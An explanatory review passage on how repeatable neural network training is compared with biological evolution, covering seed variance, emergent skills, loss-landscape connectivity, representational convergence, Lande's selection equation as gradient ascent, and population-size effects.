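Small differences in measured accuracy can also come from the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited supply of similar questions. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08. The ratio of their squares is the share of the variance that reflects real differences in quality, about 7% for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one.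 A seed that scores best on one test is therefore often no better on the next, unless fine-tuning is as unstable as it was for the larger BERT.

### Skills that only some runs acquire

Training runs with similar average losses can differ in whether they learn a particular skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group.

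If a fraction q of runs acquire a skill, its repeatability is

q² + (1 − q)².

The probability that two runs agree on whether they learn a skill is 0.82 when 10% of runs learn it, 0.50 when half do, and 0.82 again when 90% do. Repeatability therefore falls and then rises as models grow and more runs learn the skill. A chart based on one run per model size can show a sudden jump even when the probability of success rises gradually. In the addition experiments, the most common accuracy jumped sharply at one size, while the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy mostly rose steadily.

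Tests that count a whole sum as wrong because of one wrong digit can artificially split training runs into two groups. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which varies continuously, and still found two groups.

A similar split appeared in a larger language model, Qwen2.5, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The smaller version of Qwen2.5 had about 500 million weights. Training such a model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so the researchers randomised its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times and continued training on a mixture of news and exam questions.

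| Share of exam questions in the training data | Exam accuracy of the 80 runs, smaller version |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All at about 25% or more |

Guessing would give 25%, so runs near 0% had failed to produce answers in the required form. Much of the difference between the two groups therefore reflects whether they learned the test format rather than how well they knew the subjects. With 10% exam questions, the version with 1.5 billion weights learned the format in every run. The distribution of training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak and did not show the two groups.

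*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined when skills appeared in the ten-seed Pythia models. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models learned it at both 160 million and 410 million weights. They learned it at different points in training, although larger models tended to learn it earlier.

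The skill appeared when several attention heads began to focus on the right earlier positions in the text. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the last version of the model saved before the skill appeared. This restored most of the missing performance, so learning where to attend had been the main obstacle. In a simpler task made of separate parts, networks with different seeds learned the parts in different orders and at different times.

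### The same test score, different behaviour elsewhere

McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) is the best-known demonstration that models with equal scores can behave differently. The researchers fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier.

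All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of them on average. With three possible labels, two models with 84% accuracy would have agreed only about 72% of the time if their errors had been independent, so the models shared many of their mistakes. All 100 got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong, some of which probably had incorrect labels.

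McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words, which is wrong for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The models' accuracy on examples of this kind ranged from 0% to 66%. They were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of HANS, so the variation was concentrated where the word-overlap shortcut failed.

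McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss landscape contains many minima that training is equally likely to reach. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) used the same 100 models to test the connection between the landscape and generalization. They found low loss barriers between models that did well on the word-overlap test and between models that did badly, but high barriers between the two groups. They measured these barriers on ordinary MNLI examples, so the landscape of the original task was related to how the models behaved on a different one.

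They then sorted the models into two groups using only the barriers. Models in the larger group tended to use sentence structure, while those in the smaller group treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Group membership predicted performance on the shortcut test much better than the sharpness of the minima did. They also found similar groups when the task was detecting paraphrases or judging whether sentences are grammatical.

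With more training on the paraphrase task, some models near the boundary between the two groups moved towards the larger group, but those near the centre of either group became more firmly separated from the other. This separation contrasts with the earlier finding that image classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained network share a basin.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a later study of the same BERT models, describes grouping them by barriers and grouping them by test performance as essentially equivalent. That is slightly too strong, because Juneja and colleagues found that models near the boundary between groups showed intermediate behavior.

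Zhao and colleagues found a comparable split in language models trained from scratch. They trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using question examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. They then tested which rule each model had learned on new sentences where the two rules gave different answers. When 90% of the other training sentences were chosen to favour the grammatical rule, most six-layer models scored 100% but some scored 0%, so these models applied a rule consistently but did not all learn the same one. The smaller three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently.

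### Different algorithms for the same sum

Networks can also give the same answers by different methods. A clear example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that small networks learn for this task.

The Clock algorithm turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. The number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2.

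The Pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, much like a cut across a pizza, so the line identifies the answer. If θ is the angle of each number, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)
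Pizza: |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c).

The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks as the two numbers get farther apart on the circle. For 4 and 10, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so the score is 0 for every answer. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once. If each copy spaces the numbers around the circle differently, a pair that gives a weak score in one copy can give a strong score in another.

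The architecture strongly influences which algorithm a network learns. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports sharp switches between two algorithms for modular addition as the network's width or attention strength changes. Two runs with the same architecture may therefore learn the same algorithm far more often than two runs with slightly different architectures, even if all the networks add correctly.

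Two later papers argue that the algorithms have more in common than it seems. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method for identifying a number from several pieces of partial information. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), which examined 100 seeds for each of three network depths, argues that networks trained on modular addition tend to produce output scores with a common geometric shape.

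These claims are compatible with the original finding because they describe the networks more abstractly. A coarser description can only raise repeatability, so agreement at some abstract level is not surprising in itself. The abstract description is useful if it predicts something about new networks, but so far the evidence comes from a single arithmetic task.

Networks from separate runs can also differ in detail when they use the same kind of algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks trained on addition with 31 numbers. Its test for the type of algorithm is based on how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs of numbers that are equally far apart. Values below 0.6 indicate the Pizza algorithm, and every network's value was at least 0.976. Yet the full tables of answer scores from two seeds had a correlation of only 0.446, so one network's scores accounted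 for about a fifth of the variation in the other's. One possible reason is that each network used a small set of spacings around the circle, and these sets may have differed between seeds.

### Barriers as evidence about mechanism

Algorithms for most tasks are harder to identify than those for addition. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) proposed a more general way to compare networks' mechanisms, based on which changes to the input leave each network's output the same. Suppose one network recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. Replacing the grass with sand changes only the second network's output, so the two have different mechanisms even if they both label every training image correctly.

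Lubana and colleagues argue that two networks use different mechanisms if no straight path of low loss connects them. Juneja and colleagues' results on text classifiers fit this claim. The claim holds only after accounting for symmetries, because reordering a network's units can create a barrier without changing its mechanism.

Two networks can use different mechanisms even when no barrier separates them. The flat line of minima described earlier, where p + q = 1, includes one network that ignores input b and another that ignores input a, so their mechanisms differ by Lubana and colleagues' definition.

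Lubana and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a network's mechanism unchanged. A network that relied on a misleading feature, such as an image's background, could still rely on it after further training. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network can therefore all keep the same poor mechanism. The researchers developed a fine-tuning method that uses connectivity in the loss landscape to change the mechanism.

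### Similar internal representations

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that the input produces in one of its layers. Two networks may arrange these numbers differently, so researchers usually compare the relations between inputs. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), begins with a table for each network showing how similar its representations of every pair of inputs are. After centring the tables so that their rows and columns average zero, it computes

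CKA = ΣKᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ/√(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣK′ᵢⱼ²),

where Kᵢⱼ and K′ᵢⱼ are the entries for inputs i and j in the two tables. Reordering the units or rotating the representation does not affect the result.

A more local measure is the overlap between an input's nearest neighbours in one network and its nearest neighbours in another. If four of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, its overlap is 0.4. With 1,000 photographs, chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.01.

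Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues trained thousands of networks for *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* and found that some sets of networks were connected by low-loss curves but gave rather different outputs, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). Connectivity and similarity are therefore separate properties. Wider networks gave more similar outputs. Small networks and those trained on partly incorrect labels were often poorly connected. Test accuracy was highest when the networks were well connected, similar to one another and in flat regions of the loss landscape.

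*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision models and language models grow, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. It argues that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

Part of the apparent convergence may come from how similarity is measured. A larger model has more dimensions in which chance similarities can arise. It also has more layers, so researchers who report the best match between any two layers have more pairs to choose from. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for both effects by shuffling the correspondence between inputs to estimate the similarity expected by chance.

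After this correction, similarity largely stopped increasing with model size under CKA and other global measures, but it still increased under measures of nearest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that this comparison mixes two questions, because the measures differ both in scale and in whether they use exact distances. It tests the two separately and concludes that models converge more on which items are related than on the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours.

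Philosophical objections concern what the models could be converging on. Huh and colleagues describe the target using the probabilities of events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but objects that a probability distribution is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. A more precise version of the claim is that the similarity between two events in the model should equal

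log(P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))),

which measures how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance. If each occurs 10% of the time and both occur together 5% of the time, they coincide five times as often as chance would predict, and the value is log 5, or about 1.6. This gives the models a definite common target, but it makes the target a set of statistics about which things occur together, which is a more modest claim than convergence on reality.

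*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that correlations are not enough to determine what a representation is about. An internal state that responds to both dogs and foxes could represent dogs, with occasional errors, or it could represent anything that is a dog or a fox. Two networks could share this state without sharing a correct idea of dogs. This weakens the claim about reality but does not affect the measured agreement on neighbours.

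### How far data and architecture explain the agreement

Training runs with the same data and architecture agree most closely on loss and average accuracy. They agree moderately on individual answers and on which inputs the models treat as similar, and least on exact weights. Mechanisms and behaviour in new conditions have no fixed place in this ranking because their repeatability depends on the task. They can be the same in nearly every run on one task, while on another the runs can split into two groups.

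When the training examples favour one answer over the alternatives, the data explain much of the agreement between runs. A word-overlap rule and a grammatical rule give the same answer on many MNLI examples, so models can score almost equally well with different mixtures of the two. More examples on which the rules differ should make the outcome more repeatable, and the exam experiments by Zhao and colleagues show such an effect for answer format. In their question experiments, models were more likely to learn the grammatical rule when all the other training sentences favoured it, but some still learned the word-order rule.

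Architecture determines which solutions are available and how easily training finds them, as the switch between the Clock and Pizza algorithms and the reliability of larger models show. The learning rule may matter less. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained with different rules had output correlations of 0.427 to 0.467, about the same as the 0.446 between networks trained with one rule and different seeds. All the networks had the same data and architecture, which probably account for most of the agreement, at least in this small task.

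Vision models and language models have different designs and inputs, so shared architecture cannot explain why they represent the same things as similar. But photographs and text both record the world and what people choose to notice in it. The similarity could come from the world itself or from people's choices, and comparing models trained on human photographs and human writing cannot separate these two explanations.

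## How far evolution and training are comparable

Repeated runs of evolution or training produce similar fitness or loss more reliably than they produce similar genotypes or weights. A result about one process can carry over to the other if both obey the same mathematics, but if they merely resemble each other, the result is only a hypothesis about the other process.

| In evolution | In training | Basis of the comparison | Where it weakens |
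|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights | Resemblance | Genotypes change letter by letter, weights by any small amount |
| Phenotype | Function | Shared mathematics (the bound linking probability to simplicity) | The bound ignores both selection and training data |
| Neutral network | Surface of minima | Resemblance | Weights on the surface may agree only on the training data |
| Developmental bias | Architecture | Shared mathematics, for small changes | Development evolves, while engineers usually fix the architecture |
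| Heritable variation | The optimizer's reshaping of the gradient | Shared mathematics, for small steps | Selection uses up variation |
| Genetic drift | Batch noise | Resemblance | Drift depends on population size, batch noise on the examples and weights |

### Selection as a gradient step

The response equation, Δz = Gβ, describes a step of gradient ascent. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande wrote the selection gradient β as the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness, W̄, which gives

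Δz = G∇ln W̄.

Many optimizers change a network's weights by

Δw = −ηP∇L,

where the matrix P lengthens the step in some directions and shortens it in others. G has the same role in evolution as ηP has in training.

Selection produces this step without anyone calculating a slope. Suppose half of a population has a trait value z of −1 and half has 1, so the average is 0 and the variance is 1. If fitness is 1 + 0.1z, the two halves leave 0.9 and 1.1 offspring per individual. If offspring inherit the trait exactly, the next generation's average is 0.1. With trait values of −2 and 2, the variance is 4 and the average rises by 0.4. In both cases, the change in the average is the variance multiplied by the fitness slope of 0.1.

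Computer scientists usually use evolutionary methods when they cannot calculate a gradient. Grimmer (2026) argues in *Direct From Darwin* that this reflects the history of computing rather than the mathematics of evolution. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) groups Lande's equation with stochastic gradient descent and natural gradient descent, a method that adapts P using statistics of the gradient noise.

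Selection also resembles Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to jump straight to the top of a simple peak. For one normally distributed trait, a formula in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) gives the change in the average after time t as

slope/(1/(tV) + C),

where V is the starting variance and C the curvature of fitness. Suppose the peak is 10 units away, V is 1 and C is 0.1, so the slope is 1. The average has moved 5 units by t = 10 and 9 units by t = 90, approaching the 10 units of a full Newton step. Meanwhile, the variance falls to 0.5 and then to 0.1, because selection removes the variation it acts on. Continued adaptation needs new mutations to replace it.

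Developmental bias and network architecture can be described with the same mathematics. Suppose a matrix J describes how much each trait or output changes when each gene or weight changes slightly. If the genetic values have covariance c, the traits have covariance G = JcJᵀ. In a network, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the outputs by −ηJJᵀ times the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. JJᵀ therefore acts like a G matrix.

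The earlier model of bad medical advice shows the effect. Its tendency to give bad advice was u + 0.5v on medical questions and u on all others, so

JJᵀ = [1.25, 1; 1, 1],

with the semicolon separating the rows. Training on medical questions alone raises the tendency on other questions by 1 for every 1.25 on medical ones, which is the ratio of 0.8 found earlier. Selection on one trait changes a correlated trait in the same way. In larger networks and in real development, J itself changes along the way, so the calculation holds only for small changes.

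### Where the link fails

In Lande's equation, the average trait changes in one step per generation, and a step can be long enough to overshoot a peak. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (Ridenhour, 2026) proves that a population near a peak stays near it if the largest genetic variance in any direction is below 2/L, where L is a bound on how fast the slope changes. To be sure of reaching the peak, the population also needs enough variation in every direction over time, because it can stall if variation in one direction dies out too quickly.

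For a single trait, each generation multiplies the distance to the peak by 1 − pa, where p is the genetic variance and a the curvature. If pa is 0.5, the distance halves each time. If pa is 1.7, the population overshoots the peak but still converges, and if pa is 2.2, the population ends up farther away each time. Gradient descent also becomes unstable when this product exceeds 2, with the learning rate in place of p. Ridenhour's conditions also apply to evolution strategies, optimization programs that search with a random cloud of candidate solutions.

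Overshooting can change which peak a population reaches. In one of Ridenhour's examples, a valley separates two peaks with heights of 64 and 37, and a population starts near the higher one. With a variance of about 0.010 in the direction across the valley, the population overshoots slightly and then settles on the higher peak. With a variance of 0.043, its first step crosses the valley and it settles on the lower peak.

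This failure is less likely in a standard biological model, where fitness falls away from the peak as a bell curve with variance ω². If the trait has total variance V, the curvature of log mean fitness is 1/(ω² + V). The heritable variance G cannot exceed V, so G/(ω² + V) is always below 1 and the trait's average never overshoots the peak. More variation lengthens the step but also flattens the surface, because mean fitness then averages over more of the peak. Raising the learning rate doesn't flatten the loss landscape, so a longer step can still overshoot.

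The link between evolution and training also weakens when evolution proceeds by single mutations. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic study algorithms that try random changes to a network's weights and keep the best one. They prove that, on a smooth loss surface with a nonzero slope, the chosen change approaches a step of stochastic gradient descent as the number of trials grows without limit and the steps become very small.

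Large networks are far from that limit. In two dimensions, a quarter of all random directions lie within 45 degrees of the steepest one. In 100 dimensions, the share is less than one in 10 quadrillion, according to a formula given by Kucharavy and colleagues. Random search can still make progress, because half of all directions lie within 90 degrees of the steepest one, and a small step in any of them helps. But its individual steps look very little like those of gradient descent.

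Noise is another difference. Grimmer shows that stochastic gradient descent and several relatives of Newton's method can simulate an evolving population exactly, but only with added random drift of the right size. For one trait, the variance of this drift is approximately

μ² − (V_next − V_now),

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds each generation and V is the variance within the group of individuals being followed. If μ² is 0.01 and V falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the drift must have a variance of 0.06. Variation that disappears within groups has to reappear as random differences between them. Ordinary batch noise does not follow this rule. The derivation also assumes asexual reproduction and continuous genotypes, and the popular optimizer Adam fits only after a change to its momentum, the part of each step that it carries over from earlier ones.

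### What population size changes

Even on a fixed fitness landscape, the repeatability of evolution depends on population size. Szendro, Franke and colleagues (2012), in *Predictability of evolution depends nonmonotonically on population size*, simulated populations on a measured landscape of eight mutations in the fungus *Aspergillus niger*. Evolution was at first more predictable in larger populations, because mutations with large benefits were more likely to outcompete others. In still larger populations it became less predictable, because double mutants arose often enough for populations to cross fitness valleys.

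A rough calculation shows why. Eight sites allow 8 single mutants and 28 double mutants. Suppose each site mutates once in 100,000 births.

| Population size | A given single mutant arises | A given double mutant arises in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Once in 10 generations | Once in a million generations |
| 10 million | 100 times per generation | Once in 1,000 generations |

In the smaller population, which beneficial mutation appears first is random. The larger population always contains every mutant with one mutation, so the fittest of them usually wins. But it also produces a double mutant about once in 36 generations, and which one is random. That estimate is low because existing single mutants can mutate again.

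A double mutant can spread even if each of its mutations is harmful alone. The harmful single mutants stay rare, but one of them may mutate again before it dies out. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) adds that a beneficial mutation takes longer to take over a large population, which gives the original type more time to produce double mutants. It also finds that the chance of crossing a fitness valley rises over some ranges of population size and falls over others.

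Experiments support the first part of this pattern more clearly than the second. *Mutation supply and the repeatability of selection for antibiotic resistance* (2017) notes that repeatability increased with population size in several experiments. Other experiments found a non-monotonic relationship, but apparently for a different reason than in the simulations. *Universality and predictability in molecular quantitative genetics* describes the final genotype as generally hard to predict, except at particular settings, or "sweet spots", where predictability is high.

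Drift can even remove the influence of the landscape's connections on long-run outcomes. Srivastava and colleagues describe models in which mutations are rare but harmful ones sometimes spread, so populations never stop at a peak. If the process is statistically reversible, the long-run probability of finding a population at a given genotype depends on the fitness values and not on which genotypes are neighbours. Valleys and detours then affect how long a population takes to reach a genotype. The contrast resembles the earlier one between Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

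Sexual populations also undergo recombination, which has no direct counterpart in gradient training. Recombination combines beneficial mutations from different individuals, which speeds up the climb to a nearby fitness peak. Once the population is there, recombination breaks up the rare combinations of mutations that could lead away from it.

### What the optimizer changes

The learning rate can select among minima much as genetic variance selected among Ridenhour's peaks. Turned upside down, his surface has a deep minimum with a curvature of 72 and a shallower one with a curvature of 36. Gradient descent can settle in the deep minimum only if the learning rate is below 0.028, and in the shallower one only if it is below 0.056. At a learning rate of 0.043, only the shallower minimum is stable.

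Kucharavy and colleagues cite experiments in which the noise from training on small batches helped networks work well on new data. With large batches, adding artificial noise could recover this benefit, and the exact distribution of the noise made little difference.

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two optimizers used for language models, AdamW and Muon. AdamW scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, so that an update has similar strength in every direction. Both also shrink the weights at a rate λ. If training converges, this prevents AdamW from ending with any weight larger than 1/λ in size, and Muon from ending with any matrix that stretches an input by more than a factor of 1/λ.

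These limits allow different solutions. If λ is 1, a two-by-two matrix of 1s satisfies AdamW's limit but violates Muon's, because it doubles the length of the input (1, 1). The identity matrix satisfies both.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in wide enough networks with one hidden layer, all the zero-loss solutions within one optimizer's limit form a connected set. The sets for two optimizers may overlap or be separate, depending on the data and on λ. The proof covers all solutions within the limit, though training may not be able to reach them all. They also construct a problem for a network with two hidden units in which the AdamW and Muon solutions lie in separate pieces, and any path between them must pass through a loss of at least 0.5.

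They then trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 30 million or 50 million weights. After alignment, straight paths between two models trained with AdamW had average barriers of 0.26 to 0.45, depending on the training text. Between two models trained with Muon, the range was 0.18 to 0.43. Adding one trained bend to the path reduced every average barrier to 0.06 or less.

A bent path also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model, but the structure of the weights, measured by stable rank, changed along it. Stable rank is high when a matrix stretches inputs about equally in many directions and close to 1 when one direction dominates.

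| Position on the path | Stable rank of one weight matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW model | 60.6 | 3.51 |
| 30% of the way | 77.8 | 3.55 |
| Halfway | 100.3 | 3.53 |
| 70% of the way | 108.1 | 3.55 |
| Muon model | 139.9 | 3.48 |

The two models have almost the same loss, so their weight structure reflects how the team trained them more than how well they perform. Part of the difference could come from the learning rate and weight decay rather than the optimizer, because the team tuned both separately for each optimizer. Some models partway along such paths also did better on unfamiliar text than the average of the two ends, which shows that the path contains different functions.

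### An argument from evolution to future systems

These parallels suggest a way to predict what large optimized systems will be like:

1. Good solutions are connected or share basins.
2. Separate runs therefore reach equivalent solutions.
3. What holds of one process holds of the other.
4. The traits that evolution repeated therefore predict the traits of future optimized systems.

Each step has some evidence, but the conclusion follows only if they all hold for the same kind of system and at the same level of description.

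### How common connected solutions are

The best evidence for connected solutions comes from wide neural networks, where mathematicians have proved that low-loss paths connect them. In biology, the high peaks of the DHFR landscape share most of their basins. Srivastava and colleagues cite a second large landscape, for the bacterial gene regulator TetR, that is also rugged but easy to navigate.

However, every measured fitness landscape is tiny. The DHFR landscape is about a thousand times larger than the eight-mutation landscapes that Lobkovsky and Koonin reviewed in 2012, but it covers only nine DNA bases. A gene of 900 bases has about 10⁵⁴² possible sequences.

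In House of Cards landscapes, small examples understate how connected solutions are, because each additional site could open a detour around a valley. This does not hold in the block model, where barriers within a block are permanent. According to Srivastava and colleagues, researchers do not yet know which patterns of epistasis make a landscape both rugged and easy to navigate, or how common such landscapes are in nature. Any claim about connectivity across whole genomes is therefore an extrapolation from a few short stretches of DNA.

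### Why connected solutions need not be equivalent

Separate runs often reach solutions with similar fitness or loss, but connections within a landscape can make the exact genotype or weights less repeatable. Where basins overlap, a population can end at any of several peaks, as happened in the DHFR simulations. Similarly, the path between the models trained with AdamW and Muon joins clearly different sets of weights. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* notes that the peak a population reaches depends on where it starts, which mutations occur, their order and whether they spread.

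Shared starting points can make outcomes look more repeatable than they are. Lenski's twelve populations all came from one clone, and fine-tuned language models often come from the same pretrained network. If runs from start A reach outcome X 90% of the time and otherwise reach Y, while runs from start B do the reverse, then two runs agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 when they share a start and 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 when they don't. An experiment that used only start A would greatly overestimate how often runs agree in general.

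Defenders of the argument might answer that future systems will share starting points too. If so, repeated outcomes can help predict what systems with the same start will do, but they aren't evidence that the landscape leads different starts to one solution. In the BCL-2 experiments, distantly related starting proteins mostly acquired different mutations.

### Carrying results from one process to the other

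In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) makes a strong case for applying machine learning theory to evolution. He treats natural selection as a learning algorithm, with regulatory connections between genes as its adjustable weights, past environments as its training data, and new environments as its test. Many regulatory networks may be equally fit in past environments but respond differently to a new one.

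Frank's argument builds on a pattern called double descent. As a network gains weights, its error on new inputs first falls, then rises to a peak near the point where the network can only just fit its training data. With still more weights, the error falls again. One explanation is that a larger network has many ways to fit the data and training favours the simple ones. Frank expects selection on large regulatory networks to have the same effect. He predicts that yeast cope with new conditions better than bacteria, that multicellular organisms do better still, and that old regulatory circuits work in a wider range of conditions than recent ones.

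Frank offers these as predictions and presents no new data. Comparing yeast with bacteria would be a weak test, because they also differ in population size, ancestry and way of life. A better test would be to evolve regulatory networks of several sizes under the same conditions and then move them all to new conditions.

An earlier scheme of Frank's divides many algorithms into a force, a metric, a bias and noise. Grimmer objects that such a scheme classifies algorithms without identifying an evolutionary mechanism that could carry them out. The same objection applies to any argument based only on similar equations. Two populations can both obey Lande's equation and still evolve differently because their G matrices differ.

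A result about evolution or training can be applied to the other if its conditions hold there too, so each result has to be checked separately. The limit on step size applies to both processes because its proof relies only on features they share. A theorem about the Adam optimizer, however, supports no definite conclusion about evolving populations until someone shows that populations take similar steps.

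### Predicting future systems

Unrelated lineages may repeatedly evolve the same trait because it solves a problem that any successful system has to solve. Future systems that face this problem might then develop the trait too. But evolution can also repeat a trait because of how organisms are built. Sticklebacks repeatedly lost their pelvic spines partly because one stretch of their DNA breaks easily, and neural networks have no equivalent of that fragile DNA.

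Fitness landscapes also change as environments change. *Adaptive evolution of molecular phenotypes* (2014) models a trait whose best value moves over time. In the model, predictability can stay high if selection is strong enough and the best value moves slowly. The paper measures predictability by comparing the spread of the trait within one population to its spread across all populations. If both distributions are normal, with standard deviations of 1 within the population and 1.25 across all populations, predictability is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the standard deviation across all populations is 10 instead, predictability is 0.1.

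Interactions between species can even make outcomes more repeatable. Srivastava and colleagues cite 2026 simulations by Hablützel and colleagues in which two species evolving together on small landscapes reached the same endpoints more often than a species evolving alone. But these results concern particular models of change. A new kind of training data or a new architecture could change a network's landscape abruptly, and the model of slow movement doesn't cover abrupt changes.

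A prediction about training drawn from evolution is more reliable if it rests on a cause that both processes share. Frequent mutations favour genotypes that tolerate mutation, and noisy training steps can favour weights that tolerate small changes. One can therefore predict that a system trained with more noise will tend to end in flatter regions of the loss landscape, and test this by varying the noise. The prediction may not extend to the system's behaviour. Kucharavy and colleagues argue that flatness has more to do with redundancy, meaning that a network can recognise the same feature in several ways, than with how well the network performs on new data.
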